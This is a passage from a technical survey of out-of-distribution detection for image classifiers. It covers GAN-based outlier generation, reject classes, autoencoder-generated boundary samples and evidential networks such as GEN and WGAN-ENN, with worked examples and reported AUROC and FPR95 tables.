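| Ambiguous ID image | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.01 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.30 | −0.36 | 1.98 | 1.62 | −2.33 |
| Noise | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.98 | 1.97 | −1.99 |

The generator of Lee and colleagues minimises the sum, so it moves towards the ambiguous image. ConfGAN's generator maximises the whole loss, including the GAN term, so it moves towards the noise instead. The classifier is badly wrong on noise and will learn a good deal from it, but noise is also the easiest kind of outlier to make without a GAN.

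Reversing only the KL term to keep the samples realistic would be worse. The generator would then minimise the difference in the last column, and its best choice would be the typical ID image, so the classifier would have to lower its confidence on the images it should recognise. In the joint objective of Lee and colleagues, the KL term pushed the samples out of the data while the GAN term pulled them in, but the reversed KL term would pull them in too.

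The unfamiliar object is the most useful of the four for near-OOD detection, but it ranks second under both versions. It would rank first only if the classifier were more confident on it than on the noise (for ConfGAN) or the typical image (for the other version), with a difference of about 0.35 in the KL term for both.

So nothing in ConfGAN's objective keeps the samples near the data, though other factors might. A convolutional generator tends to produce smooth shapes and textures more readily than independent pixels, and it can only reach images within the allowed range of pixel values. Also, once the classifier has learned to be unsure about noise, the KL term for noise falls, and the generator's loss may then favour the unfamiliar object. If the output on noise became (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the sum for noise would drop from 1.97 to about zero, and the unfamiliar object would rank first.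 Over many rounds the generator could work through one region of misplaced confidence after another, though it could return to an earlier region if the classifier's confidence there rose again.

Better detection of noise and other far-OOD images can by itself substantially raise an average AUROC over several OOD datasets, so the average would not show which regions the generator had covered. Separate figures for near-OOD data would be needed to show whether ConfGAN detects the unfamiliar objects that most resemble the training classes.

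### The two directions of the KL divergence

The reversal also changes which direction of the KL divergence is suitable, and Sricharan and Srivastava consider both. The confidence loss uses $KL(U\,\|\,P)$, which has no upper limit. The reverse, $KL(P\,\|\,U)$, equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of $P$, so it reaches its maximum of $\log K$ only when one class has all the probability.

For a generator that should find confident mistakes, the second form is the better guide. Compare the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) with an output that gives two classes almost exactly 0.5 each and the third one in a million:

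| Output | Confidence | $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ | $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.000001) | 0.50 | 3.97 | 0.41 |

A generator that maximised $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ would favour the second output, where the classifier has only ruled out one class and does not distinguish between the other two. Maximising $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ favours the first output.

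For the classifier, the gradient of $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ with respect to the top logit is $P_k - 1/K$, which approaches 2/3 as the confidence approaches 1 in a three-class problem. The gradient of $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ is $P_k(\log P_k + H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the output. It is about 0.09 at a confidence of 0.98 and about 0.001 at 0.9999, so a classifier trained with $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ would receive almost no correction on the images where it was most overconfident. In the four-candidate example, using $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ for the generator changes the values but not the order of preference.

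## Covering the whole boundary with a reject class and autoencoder samples

Joint training assumes that the generator finds outliers on every side of the ID data, and that a classifier trained to have low confidence on those outliers will also have low confidence on everything beyond them. In 2019 a group at the University of Waterloo disputed both assumptions. The group first analysed classifiers trained with the confidence loss and concluded that they can still be arbitrarily confident far from the data. It recommended a reject class instead, an extra output (K+1) that the classifier learns to assign to outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) then replaced the GAN with an autoencoder designed to place outliers all around the data.

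### Why low confidence need not spread

The argument starts from the theorem that every logit of a ReLU network eventually becomes a linear function of distance along a ray. For the output to stay uniform along the whole ray, all K logits must have exactly the same slope. The confidence loss controls the output only at the finite set of outliers used in training, which lie near the data, so nothing makes the slopes exactly equal further out.

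Suppose the slopes of a two-class network's logits still differ by 0.01 after training. At a distance of 10, the logits differ by 0.1 and the confidence is 0.52, which is close to uniform. At a distance of 1,000, they differ by 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

A reject class only needs its logit to have the largest slope, and small errors don't change which slope is largest. The linear growth of the logits, which ruins a uniform output, therefore helps detection. For example, if the reject logit has a slope of 1 and the two class logits have slopes of 0 and 0.01, the probability of the reject class is already 0.9999 at a distance of 10 and keeps rising.

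In a ReLU network with a reject class, one of the K+1 outputs still tends to probability 1 in almost every direction, but the theorem doesn't determine whether that output is the reject class. A unit that switches on beyond the last outlier could give an ordinary class the largest slope again. Vernekar and colleagues say the evidence that a reject class encloses the data is empirical, and their picture of a closed boundary is an ideal case in which the outliers cover every side.

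The argument about distance also matters less for images, because two 28 by 28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are never more than 28 units apart. Over that distance, a slope difference of 0.01 gives a confidence of only 0.57. Poor coverage near the data is probably the bigger problem, since a classifier can be confidently wrong there even at short distances.

### The part of the boundary that the GAN missed

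Lee and colleagues tested their generator on two-dimensional data, using a classifier already trained to give uncertain predictions for outliers. Vernekar and colleagues repeated the test but trained the GAN and classifier together from the start. Their data were points on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, with one class in each of two diagonally opposite parts. After much tuning, the generator produced points close to the data, but these covered only some of the boundary and had little variety.

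This is partly because the KL term doesn't penalise a generator for putting every sample in one spot where the classifier is uncertain, which is the problem the pull-away term was meant to correct.

The evidence is a plot of one toy dataset, with no measure of how much of the boundary the samples covered. A better-tuned GAN might have covered more of it. The researchers infer that coverage would be even harder in higher dimensions, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

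### A test in which the reject class did worse

Lee and colleagues had already tried a reject class, and it performed badly. They trained it with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[-\log P(y|x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{out}\bigl[-\log P(K+1|x)\bigr]$$

and used $1 - P(K+1|x)$ as the detection score. The ID data were CIFAR-10 images and the training outliers were SVHN images. (The text of their appendix gives the datasets the other way round, but the table's labels and the accuracies of about 80% fit only this arrangement.) The AUROC figures, in per cent, were:

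| OOD data | Reject class | Confidence loss | Reject class with ODIN | Confidence loss with ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (seen) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 5.2 | 31.8 | 47.3 | 70.6 |
| LSUN | 5.6 | 34.8 | 48.3 | 73.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 68.3 |

Without ODIN, both methods did worse than chance on every unseen dataset. On TinyImageNet, they also did worse than ordinary cross-entropy training without outliers, which had an AUROC of 39.6%. Lee and colleagues attributed the reject class's failure to overfitting on the training outliers.

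An AUROC of 5.2% means the network usually gave TinyImageNet photographs a lower probability of being outliers than it gave its own test images. This can happen if the training outliers lie on only one side of the data. Suppose the network relies on a single feature $t$, which measures how much an image looks like a house number, and the reject logit exceeds the top class logit by $4(t-2)$. A CIFAR-10 photograph at $t=0$ has a reject probability of about 0.0003, and a house number at $t=4$ has one of 0.9997. A bedroom at $t=-1$ looks even less like a house number, so its reject probability is about 0.000006 and it ranks as more in-distribution than the real ID images.

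Rounding may have lowered the AUROC here by creating ties, as it may have for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Single precision stores $1 - P(K+1|x)$ as exactly 1 once the reject probability falls below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, so all inputs below that threshold tie. The jump from 5.2% to 47.3% with ODIN, which softens the probabilities, would fit this explanation, though ODIN also changes the ranking in other ways.

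### When to prefer the reject class

Bitterwolf and colleagues later worked out what each method estimates. In an ideal network with a reject class, $1 - P(K+1|x)$ equals $p(i|x)$, the probability that $x$ came from the ID data rather than from the training outliers. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, no other score detects them better. This score also separates the ambiguous euro coin from the poker chip, which the confidence loss cannot do.

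If the test outliers differ from the training outliers, $p(i|x)$ may be uninformative. The ordinary class probabilities can still provide some evidence, because an input that gets similar probabilities for "cat" and "lorry" is probably an outlier. The score of a network trained with the confidence loss reflects this evidence. The score of a network with a reject class can too, if the detector uses the largest of the K ordinary class probabilities, which in the ideal case equals $p(i|x)\max_k q(k|x)$.

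Bitterwolf and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a more accurate network, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as outliers. Mean AUROC over seven unseen datasets was 83.6% when the reject output was the score, 88.4% with the confidence loss, and 89.6% when the score was the reject-class network's largest ordinary probability. So the reject class itself did little harm, and most of the deficit came from scoring by its output alone. On mean FPR95, where lower is better, the reject output beat the confidence loss, with 54.3% against 63.7%. The reject output was nearly perfect on smoothed noise but accepted all the uniform noise, as one might expect from a score that depends so heavily on which side the outliers are on.

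The gap nearly closed with more varied outliers. Across five combinations of ID data and real outliers, mean FPR95 was 19.3% with the reject output and 19.5% with the confidence loss, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. However, the reject output was weaker on near-OOD data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OpenImages, a large photograph collection, it accepted 72% of CIFAR-100 images, while the confidence loss accepted 54%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which also used real outliers, found that they improved reject-class detectors, but that these remained less competitive than detectors based on the ordinary classes.

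The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. House numbers lie on one side of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so training on them does little to help the network reject inputs on the other sides. If outliers surrounded the data, any path away from it would pass through a region the network had learned to reject. The case for a reject class depends on having such outliers. When the coverage is unknown, the largest probability among the ordinary classes looks like the safer score, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it for unknown situations.

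### Generating outliers on and off the manifold

Vernekar and colleagues base their generator on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An image can therefore fall outside the ID data by lying off the manifold, or by lying on it but beyond the edge of its class. An off-manifold outlier might be a digit with specks in the background, and an on-manifold outlier might be a smoothly drawn digit with a very unusual shape.

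Both come from a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a variational autoencoder that also receives the class label. Its encoder $h$ maps an image with $D$ pixel values to a vector $z$ with $d$ coordinates, and its decoder $g$ maps $z$ back to an image. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface with at most $d$ dimensions, which serves as an estimate of the data manifold.

The whole procedure runs in this order:

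1. Train the autoencoder on the labelled ID images until it converges. The researchers used $d=8$ for MNIST and $d=10$ for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

2. To make off-manifold outliers, encode a training image $x$ and compute the decoder's Jacobian $J = \partial g/\partial z$ at that point. This $D \times d$ matrix records how each pixel changes with each latent coordinate, so its columns are the directions that stay on the surface. Choose a random unit vector $v$ with $J^T v = 0$, which is at right angles to all of them, and take

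$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon v$$

with a step length $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.

3. To make on-manifold outliers, fit a Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ to the latent vectors of each class. Find the distance $r$ within which 95% of the training data fall, measured in units that allow for the Gaussian's spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Then sample uniformly from the surface

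$$(z-\hat\mu)^T\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\hat\mu) = r^2$$

and decode the samples into images.

4. Train a new classifier with K+1 outputs by cross-entropy, labelling the ID images with their own classes and all the generated images with K+1. The researchers gave the outlier class a weight of 0.1.

5. Use the probability of class K+1 to decide whether to reject a test image.

Unlike the joint GAN, the autoencoder never receives the classifier's output, so the two networks cannot keep adjusting to each other, and the researchers could generate outliers from every training image.

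The weight of 0.1 protects accuracy where outliers overlap with real data. Where ID images and outliers are equally common, the ideal reject probability is 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9%, so the classifier would still choose an ordinary class. Some overlap is certain because, by construction, 5% of the training data lie beyond the surface used in step 3.

### A worked example on a curve

Suppose the data of one class lie on the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$. One latent coordinate is enough to describe them, with the decoder $g(z) = (z, z^2)$ and the encoder $h(x) = x_1$. Let the latent values be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

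At the training point (0.5, 0.25), $z = 0.5$ and the Jacobian is $(1, 2z) = (1, 1)$, which is the direction of the curve. A unit vector at right angles to it is (0.71, −0.71), and a step of length 0.2 in that direction gives the off-manifold outlier (0.64, 0.11). The curve has a height of 0.41 at $x_1 = 0.64$, so the outlier is below it.

Because 95% of a Gaussian lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the surface in step 3 is just two points when there is one latent coordinate, $z = 0.98$ and $z = -0.98$. Decoding $z = 0.98$ gives an on-manifold outlier at (0.98, 0.96), which lies on the parabola but further out than nearly all the data.

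Off-manifold outliers alone would form a strip on each side of the parabola but leave its ends open, so a classifier could extend the class along the curve indefinitely. On-manifold outliers alone would close only the ends. On the three-dimensional data where the GAN had failed, the on-manifold outliers formed a closed boundary around each class on the sphere, and the off-manifold outliers lay beside the training points.

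### Results on digits and clothing

Vernekar and colleagues tested the method on four sets of ID data: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and the first five classes of each. The OOD data included handwritten letters (EMNIST), printed letters in many fonts (NotMNIST), characters from 50 alphabets, two kinds of noise, and random points from a sphere in pixel space. They compared the method with the jointly trained classifier of Lee and colleagues, with ODIN, and with a detector that measures Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's feature space. They also reported results for the ordinary confidence baseline.

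The table gives FPR95 in per cent for eight of the 30 pairs. Lower is better.

| ID data | OOD data | Reject class, autoencoder outliers | Joint GAN | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Ordinary confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 1.6 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| MNIST | Printed letters (used in tuning) | 0.0 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 4.1 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 2.4 | 84.5 |
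| Fashion-MNIST | Printed letters | 0.8 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 7.2 | 83.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.2 | 71.0 | 99.4 | 1.7 | 96.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Points on a sphere | 0.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | MNIST, digits 5–9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 19.7 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 75.8 | 73.5 |

Most of the gains are very large, with little loss of accuracy. The biggest drop was from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy rose slightly on its first five classes. The Mahalanobis detector came closest on the clothing images but did badly on full MNIST, where it accepted 99.9% of Gaussian noise.

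The main exception is the unseen digits, which are the test data most similar to the ID data. The new method accepted more of them than an ordinary classifier did. The autoencoder was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, so decoding a vector from the edge of the "3" class probably gives a distorted 3. Training on such samples may not help the classifier much in rejecting an 8 in normal handwriting.

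The improvement on unseen clothing is less surprising, because four of the five unseen classes are footwear and bags, while the ID classes are garments. The fifth, shirts, closely resembles the T-shirts, pullovers and coats in the training set. Shirts make up 20% of the unseen images, and the method accepted 19.7% of all unseen images. Accepting almost every shirt and rejecting almost every shoe and bag would produce that figure, but the overall rate isn't enough to confirm this.

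Vernekar and colleagues' method differs from joint training in both the outliers and the target. They take the gains as evidence that their samples cover the boundary better than the GAN's, but the reject class could account for some of the improvement. Training one classifier with a reject class on the GAN's samples, and another with a uniform target on the autoencoder's, would have separated the two effects. The results also do not show how much the on-manifold and off-manifold outliers each contributed.

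Tuning favoured the new method less than it had favoured joint training in the earlier experiments. The researchers chose its settings using ID accuracy and the AUROC on one OOD dataset (printed letters for MNIST and handwritten letters for Fashion-MNIST). They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector separately on each OOD dataset. However, for the new method they reported whichever of two scores worked better, the reject probability or the largest probability among the ordinary classes. The largest ordinary probability was better only for the digits 0 to 4, where the outliers seem to have covered the OOD data least well.

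### Larger images

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and the autoencoder's manifold has 8 dimensions, which leaves 776 directions at right angles to the manifold. Taking one step each way along every direction from each of the 60,000 training images would produce about 93 million outliers. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that covering all directions takes a lot of computation, but they found that a small number of samples was enough on their datasets. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, an autoencoder with 128 latent coordinates would have a Jacobian with about 19 million entries.

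The Jacobian may contribute little. On average, a random direction in the 784-dimensional pixel space has only 8/784, or about 1%, of its squared length along the manifold, so removing that part barely changes the direction. If $v$ is a random mixture of all 776 remaining directions, an off-manifold outlier is close to an ordinary digit with faint noise added. Even the longest step, $\epsilon = 1$, changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of only 1/28, or 0.036. MNIST digits have clean black backgrounds, so a classifier can reject such noise without losing accuracy on the test set. But it might also reject a legible digit from a slightly noisy scanner, a case the experiments did not include.

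In a 224 by 224 colour image, the same step would change each value by about 0.0026, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Larger images would need a larger step, and the best size would again depend on which OOD inputs the classifier had to detect.

On-manifold outliers become harder to place as the latent space grows. If the latent vectors of a class follow a Gaussian in 8 dimensions, the median training image lies 2.7 from the mean, and the surface enclosing 95% of the class lies at 3.9, which is 45% further out. In 100 dimensions the distances are 10.0 and 11.2, so the surface is only 12% further out and the outliers lie much closer, in relative terms, to typical members of the class.

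In 2019 the group named CIFAR and ImageNet as the next step. *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection via Explicit Boundary Sample Generation* (Vernekar, 2020), a master's thesis that combines the two lines of work, again compared detectors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Photographs would be a much harder test of the manifold estimate. A small variational autoencoder usually produces blurry reconstructions of them, so their fine texture lies off the decoder's surface. A classifier trained to reject off-manifold images could then have trouble telling the added perturbation from a real photograph's texture.

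## Generating outliers in latent space to train an evidential classifier

Vernekar and colleagues set the distance of their latent outliers by a fixed rule and gave the classifier an extra output for rejecting them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to set the distance. Their Generative Evidential Network (GEN) signals an unfamiliar input by producing little evidence for any of the K classes, without using a reject class.

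### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

A softmax classifier gives one vector of class probabilities for each input. An evidential classifier gives a distribution over such vectors. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, had the network output a number $e_k \ge 0$ for each class, the evidence, which sets the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution:

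$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The mean $\hat p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and $u$ is the uncertainty. For example, evidence of (8, 1, 1) gives parameters (9, 2, 2) and a total $S$ of 13, so the predicted probabilities are (0.69, 0.15, 0.15) and the uncertainty is 3/13, or about 0.23. With no evidence, all three parameters are 1, every probability vector is equally likely, and the uncertainty is 1.

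Evidence of (50, 50, 50) also gives equal class probabilities, but its uncertainty is only 3/153, or 0.02. This kind of output can therefore distinguish the ambiguous euro coin from the poker chip, which the confidence loss cannot do.

The classifier must still be trained to produce little evidence on poker chips. The 2018 loss used only labelled ID data, so it did not constrain the evidence on other inputs. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Sensoy and colleagues found that the 2018 classifier made uncertain predictions near the boundary between classes but, like an ordinary network, highly confident ones far from the data.

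### The loss as a density ratio

GEN sets $e_k = \exp(f_k(x))$ and trains each logit $f_k$ as a binary classifier that separates class $k$ from synthetic outliers. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the first part of its loss is

$$L_1 = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p_k}\bigl[\log \sigma(f_k(x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{out}\bigl[\log(1-\sigma(f_k(x)))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $p_k$ is the density of class $k$. Training draws equal numbers of images from each class and from the outliers, so the best possible binary classifier outputs $p_k/(p_k + p_{out})$. Solving for the evidence gives

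$$e_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)}{p_{out}(x)}$$

Evidence of (8, 1, 1) then means that, at that input, images of class 1 are eight times as common as outliers, and images of each of the other two classes are as common as outliers.

The idea comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which estimates an unknown density by training a classifier to tell data from noise. The classifier learns the ratio of the data density to the noise density, and multiplying this ratio by the known noise density gives the data density. GEN's generator produces samples but doesn't give their density, so GEN uses the ratio itself.

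Substituting the ratio into the Dirichlet formulas shows how GEN relates to the earlier methods. If the K classes are equally common,

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,q(k|x) + p_{out}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + p_{out}(x)}, \qquad u = \frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)+p_{out}(x)}$$

The first expression is the ideal output of the confidence loss with $\beta = 1$. The second is the ideal probability of a reject class when the training data contain as many outliers as ID images. So under $L_1$, an ideal GEN combines the information from both earlier outputs but adds nothing new. Any advantage must come from better outliers or from how a finite network learns.

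$L_1$ also leaves a gap, because an image of a 4 plays no part in training the output for 9. GEN therefore adds a penalty on ID images, where $y$ is the correct class and $\alpha_{-y}$ holds the parameters of all the others:

$$L_2 = (1-\hat p_y)\,KL\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha_{-y})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the wrong classes have no evidence. If class 1 is correct, the penalty is 0.31 × 0.125, or about 0.04, for evidence of (8, 1, 1), and 0.85 × 0.88, or about 0.75, for evidence of (1, 8, 1).

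On an image that could be a 4 or a 9, $L_2$ lowers the evidence for whichever digit is not the label. This reduces the total evidence, so the image looks more like an outlier. Sensoy and colleagues wanted high uncertainty on misclassified images, but the lower evidence also makes ambiguous inputs harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

### How two discriminators set the size of the perturbation

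To make an outlier, GEN encodes a training image $x$ with a variational autoencoder, which gives a latent vector $z$. A small network $G$ takes $z$ and outputs a variance for each coordinate. GEN draws a perturbation $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and those variances, and the decoder turns $z+\epsilon$ into an image $\bar x$. Training adjusts $G$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log D'(z+\epsilon) + \log(1 - D(\bar x))\bigr]$$

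Here $D$ is an ordinary GAN discriminator for images, and $D'$ estimates the probability that a latent vector is unperturbed. The first term favours perturbations too small for $D'$ to detect, and the second favours perturbations large enough for $D$ to recognise the decoded image as generated.

With some invented values for the two discriminators, the trade-off looks like this:

| Perturbation | $D'(z+\epsilon)$ | $D(\bar x)$ | Objective |
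| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.69 − 0.60 = −1.29 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.92 − 0.11 = −1.02 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.00 − 0.01 = −3.01 |

The moderate perturbation gives the best total of the two terms. In general, the samples end up where a slightly larger perturbation would lose as much on the first term as it gained on the second.

Only $D'$ is trained against the generator, as the discriminator is in an ordinary GAN. In image space, the objectives of $D$ and $G$ both improve when $D$ gives generated images a low probability. This could fail because even an unperturbed vector decodes to an imperfect copy. If the copy is so blurred that $D$ gives it 0.05, the first row of the table rises to −0.74, which is better than the moderate perturbation could score even with $D = 0$. The generator then scores best with no perturbation, so the "outliers" are blurred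 training images and the classifier learns to reject blur, which would help little against a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object. The risk is probably small for MNIST, the only image dataset for which the paper shows samples, and larger for CIFAR-10.

Since every outlier starts from a different training image, the generator cannot easily collapse onto a few images, as a GAN in input space can. But the generator's objective does not include the classifier's output, so training does not push the samples towards inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

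Training involves five updates:

1. Update the autoencoder on its usual objective plus $\log(1-D'(z+\epsilon))$, which adapts the latent space while the generator trains.
2. Update $G$ on the objective above.
3. Update $D'$ to separate $z$ from $z+\epsilon$.
4. Update $D$ to separate $x$ from $\bar x$.
5. Update the classifier on $L_1 + \mathbb{E}_{in}[L_2]$, with $\bar x$ as the outliers.

Sensoy and colleagues cycled through the first four until they converged. They do not specify when they updated the classifier, but its updates could all come afterwards, since the first four do not use the classifier.

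### Tests on digits, photographs and adversarial images

All the classifiers in the main comparison were versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998. Sensoy and colleagues compared GEN with an ordinary network, the 2018 evidential network and several Bayesian and ensemble methods, which average over many plausible sets of weights. They trained on MNIST and tested on printed letters, then trained on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other five. Both evidential networks' predictions had much higher entropy on the OOD images than those of the Bayesian methods, and the entropy of GEN's predictions was especially high. GEN's ID accuracy was 99.3% on MNIST and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 99.4% and 76% for the ordinary network.

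A network that makes high-entropy predictions for every image would also have high entropy on OOD images, so a further experiment tested how well the methods separate OOD images from ID ones. It measured AUROC on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, with the first five classes of each dataset as ID data and the last five as OOD data. GEN scored 96.5% on MNIST, about the same as the 96.6% of Lee and colleagues' jointly trained classifier. On CIFAR-10 it scored 77.5%, the highest of the methods compared.

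The score in both cases was the entropy of $\hat p$, which is also high for ambiguous ID images. Sensoy and colleagues mention this as a handicap, but it cannot explain the whole shortfall on CIFAR-10. GEN misclassified 17% of the ID test images. Even if all of them had higher entropy than every OOD image, that would lower AUROC by only 17 points, and GEN fell 22.5 points short of a perfect score. At least 5.5 points of the shortfall must come from ID images that GEN classified correctly.

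For the adversarial test, Sensoy and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss. As the shift grew and GEN began to make errors, the entropy of its predictions rose towards the maximum, while other networks stayed more confident in their errors. The results were similar on both datasets. However, this attack is designed only to cause errors. An attacker who also wanted low entropy would add that to the objective, and Hein and colleagues' search around noise images showed how easily such a search can restore confidence.

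### WGAN-ENN and conflicting evidence

Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, objected to entropy as a score because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. They call $u = K/S$ vacuity, meaning a lack of evidence, and measure conflict separately as dissonance. Writing $b_k = e_k/S$ for the belief in class $k$, dissonance is

$$\text{Diss} = \sum_{k} b_k\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq k} b_j\,\text{Bal}(j,k)}{\sum_{j\neq k} b_j}, \qquad \text{Bal}(j,k) = 1 - \frac{|b_j-b_k|}{b_j+b_k}$$

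with $\text{Bal}$ set to zero if either belief is zero. Dissonance is high when several classes have similar and substantial evidence.

| Evidence | Entropy (maximum 1) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Their system, WGAN-ENN, trains the evidential classifier jointly with a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator scores estimate the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. The classifier minimises the 2018 paper's squared-error loss minus $\beta$ times the average vacuity on generated images. The generator is trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance and raise the vacuity of its images.

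Training starts from a pretrained classifier, and each round has two discriminator updates, one generator update and one classifier update. The first generated images are poor and lie far from the data, and later ones come closer, so the classifier trains on both. Hu and colleagues stop when this distance levels off, because the classifier might forget the distant samples if training continued.

As in the joint GAN of Lee and colleagues, the generator moves towards images on which the classifier is already unsure. The vacuity term also has a weak gradient when $S$ is large, which is where correction matters most. Its derivative with respect to any $e_k$ is $-K/S^2$. In a three-class problem, the size of this derivative is about 0.018 when $S = 13$ but 0.00003 when $S = 300$.

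*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that evidential models cannot learn from training samples to which they assign zero evidence, because the gradients vanish. A penalty that removes evidence from outliers near the data could push some ID images into this zero-evidence region. GEN's $L_1$ should be less vulnerable, because its gradient on an image of class $k$ with respect to $f_k$ is $-1/(1+e_k)$, which is largest in magnitude when there is no evidence.

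Hu and colleagues reported the following AUROC percentages. The second column is for the 2018 network, and the fourth is for Lee and colleagues' method.

| ID and OOD data | Ordinary confidence | Evidential, no outliers | GEN | Joint GAN | WGAN-ENN, entropy | WGAN-ENN, vacuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, printed letters | 87.5 | 87.8 | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
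| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 88.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 52.9 | 50.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

GEN beat the 2018 network in the first three rows but did worse than ordinary confidence on both CIFAR-10 pairs. With SVHN as ID data, GEN was at chance. The 2018 network, which uses no generated outliers, was nearly at chance too, so the generator is probably not the main cause of GEN's poor result there. Hu and colleagues ran both methods with default settings on ResNet-20, a deeper network than LeNet-5, and both may have failed to train properly on SVHN.

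The last two columns come from the same network, and switching from entropy to vacuity adds at most about one point. Most of WGAN-ENN's lead over GEN must therefore come from training.

WGAN-ENN's 99.5% AUROC on CIFAR-100 is surprisingly high, given that Bitterwolf and colleagues' classifier accepted 54% of CIFAR-100 images even after training on real photographs. Buses and pickup trucks make up 2% of CIFAR-100's images and look much like CIFAR-10's vehicles. If WGAN-ENN had scored them like ordinary ID images, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 99%. Hu and colleagues also tuned its settings partly on OOD detection. The result would need independent replication before near-OOD detection could be considered solved by this method.

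### Whether the evidence counts observations

The 2018 paper presents evidence as a count of support collected from data. If so, more training data should bring more evidence. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of evidential losses it does not. For the common form with a uniform prior, their theorem gives the ideal parameters on ID data as

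$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \nu\,q(k|x)$$

where the researcher fixes $\nu$ through the weight of the regularising term. With $\nu = 10$ and true class probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the ideal parameters are (9, 2, 2), whether the training set holds a thousand images or a billion. The ten units of evidence come from a setting in the loss.

A second criticism seems to contradict this. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, cites proofs that the distributions minimising evidential losses collapse onto a single point, which amounts to infinite evidence. The regularising term explains how both results can hold. The 2018 squared-error loss contains the variance $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)/(S+1)$, which shrinks to zero as $S$ grows, so without a regulariser more evidence always lowers the loss. With a regulariser, the evidence stops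 growing at a level that depends on the regulariser's weight.

An objection similar to Shen and colleagues' applies to GEN's loss, which is not among those they list. Its ideal evidence is a ratio of two densities, which depends on the generator but not on the number of training images. Doubling the density of outliers at an input would turn evidence of (8, 1, 1) into (4, 0.5, 0.5) and raise the uncertainty from 0.23 to 0.38, even if the number of training examples in each class stayed the same.

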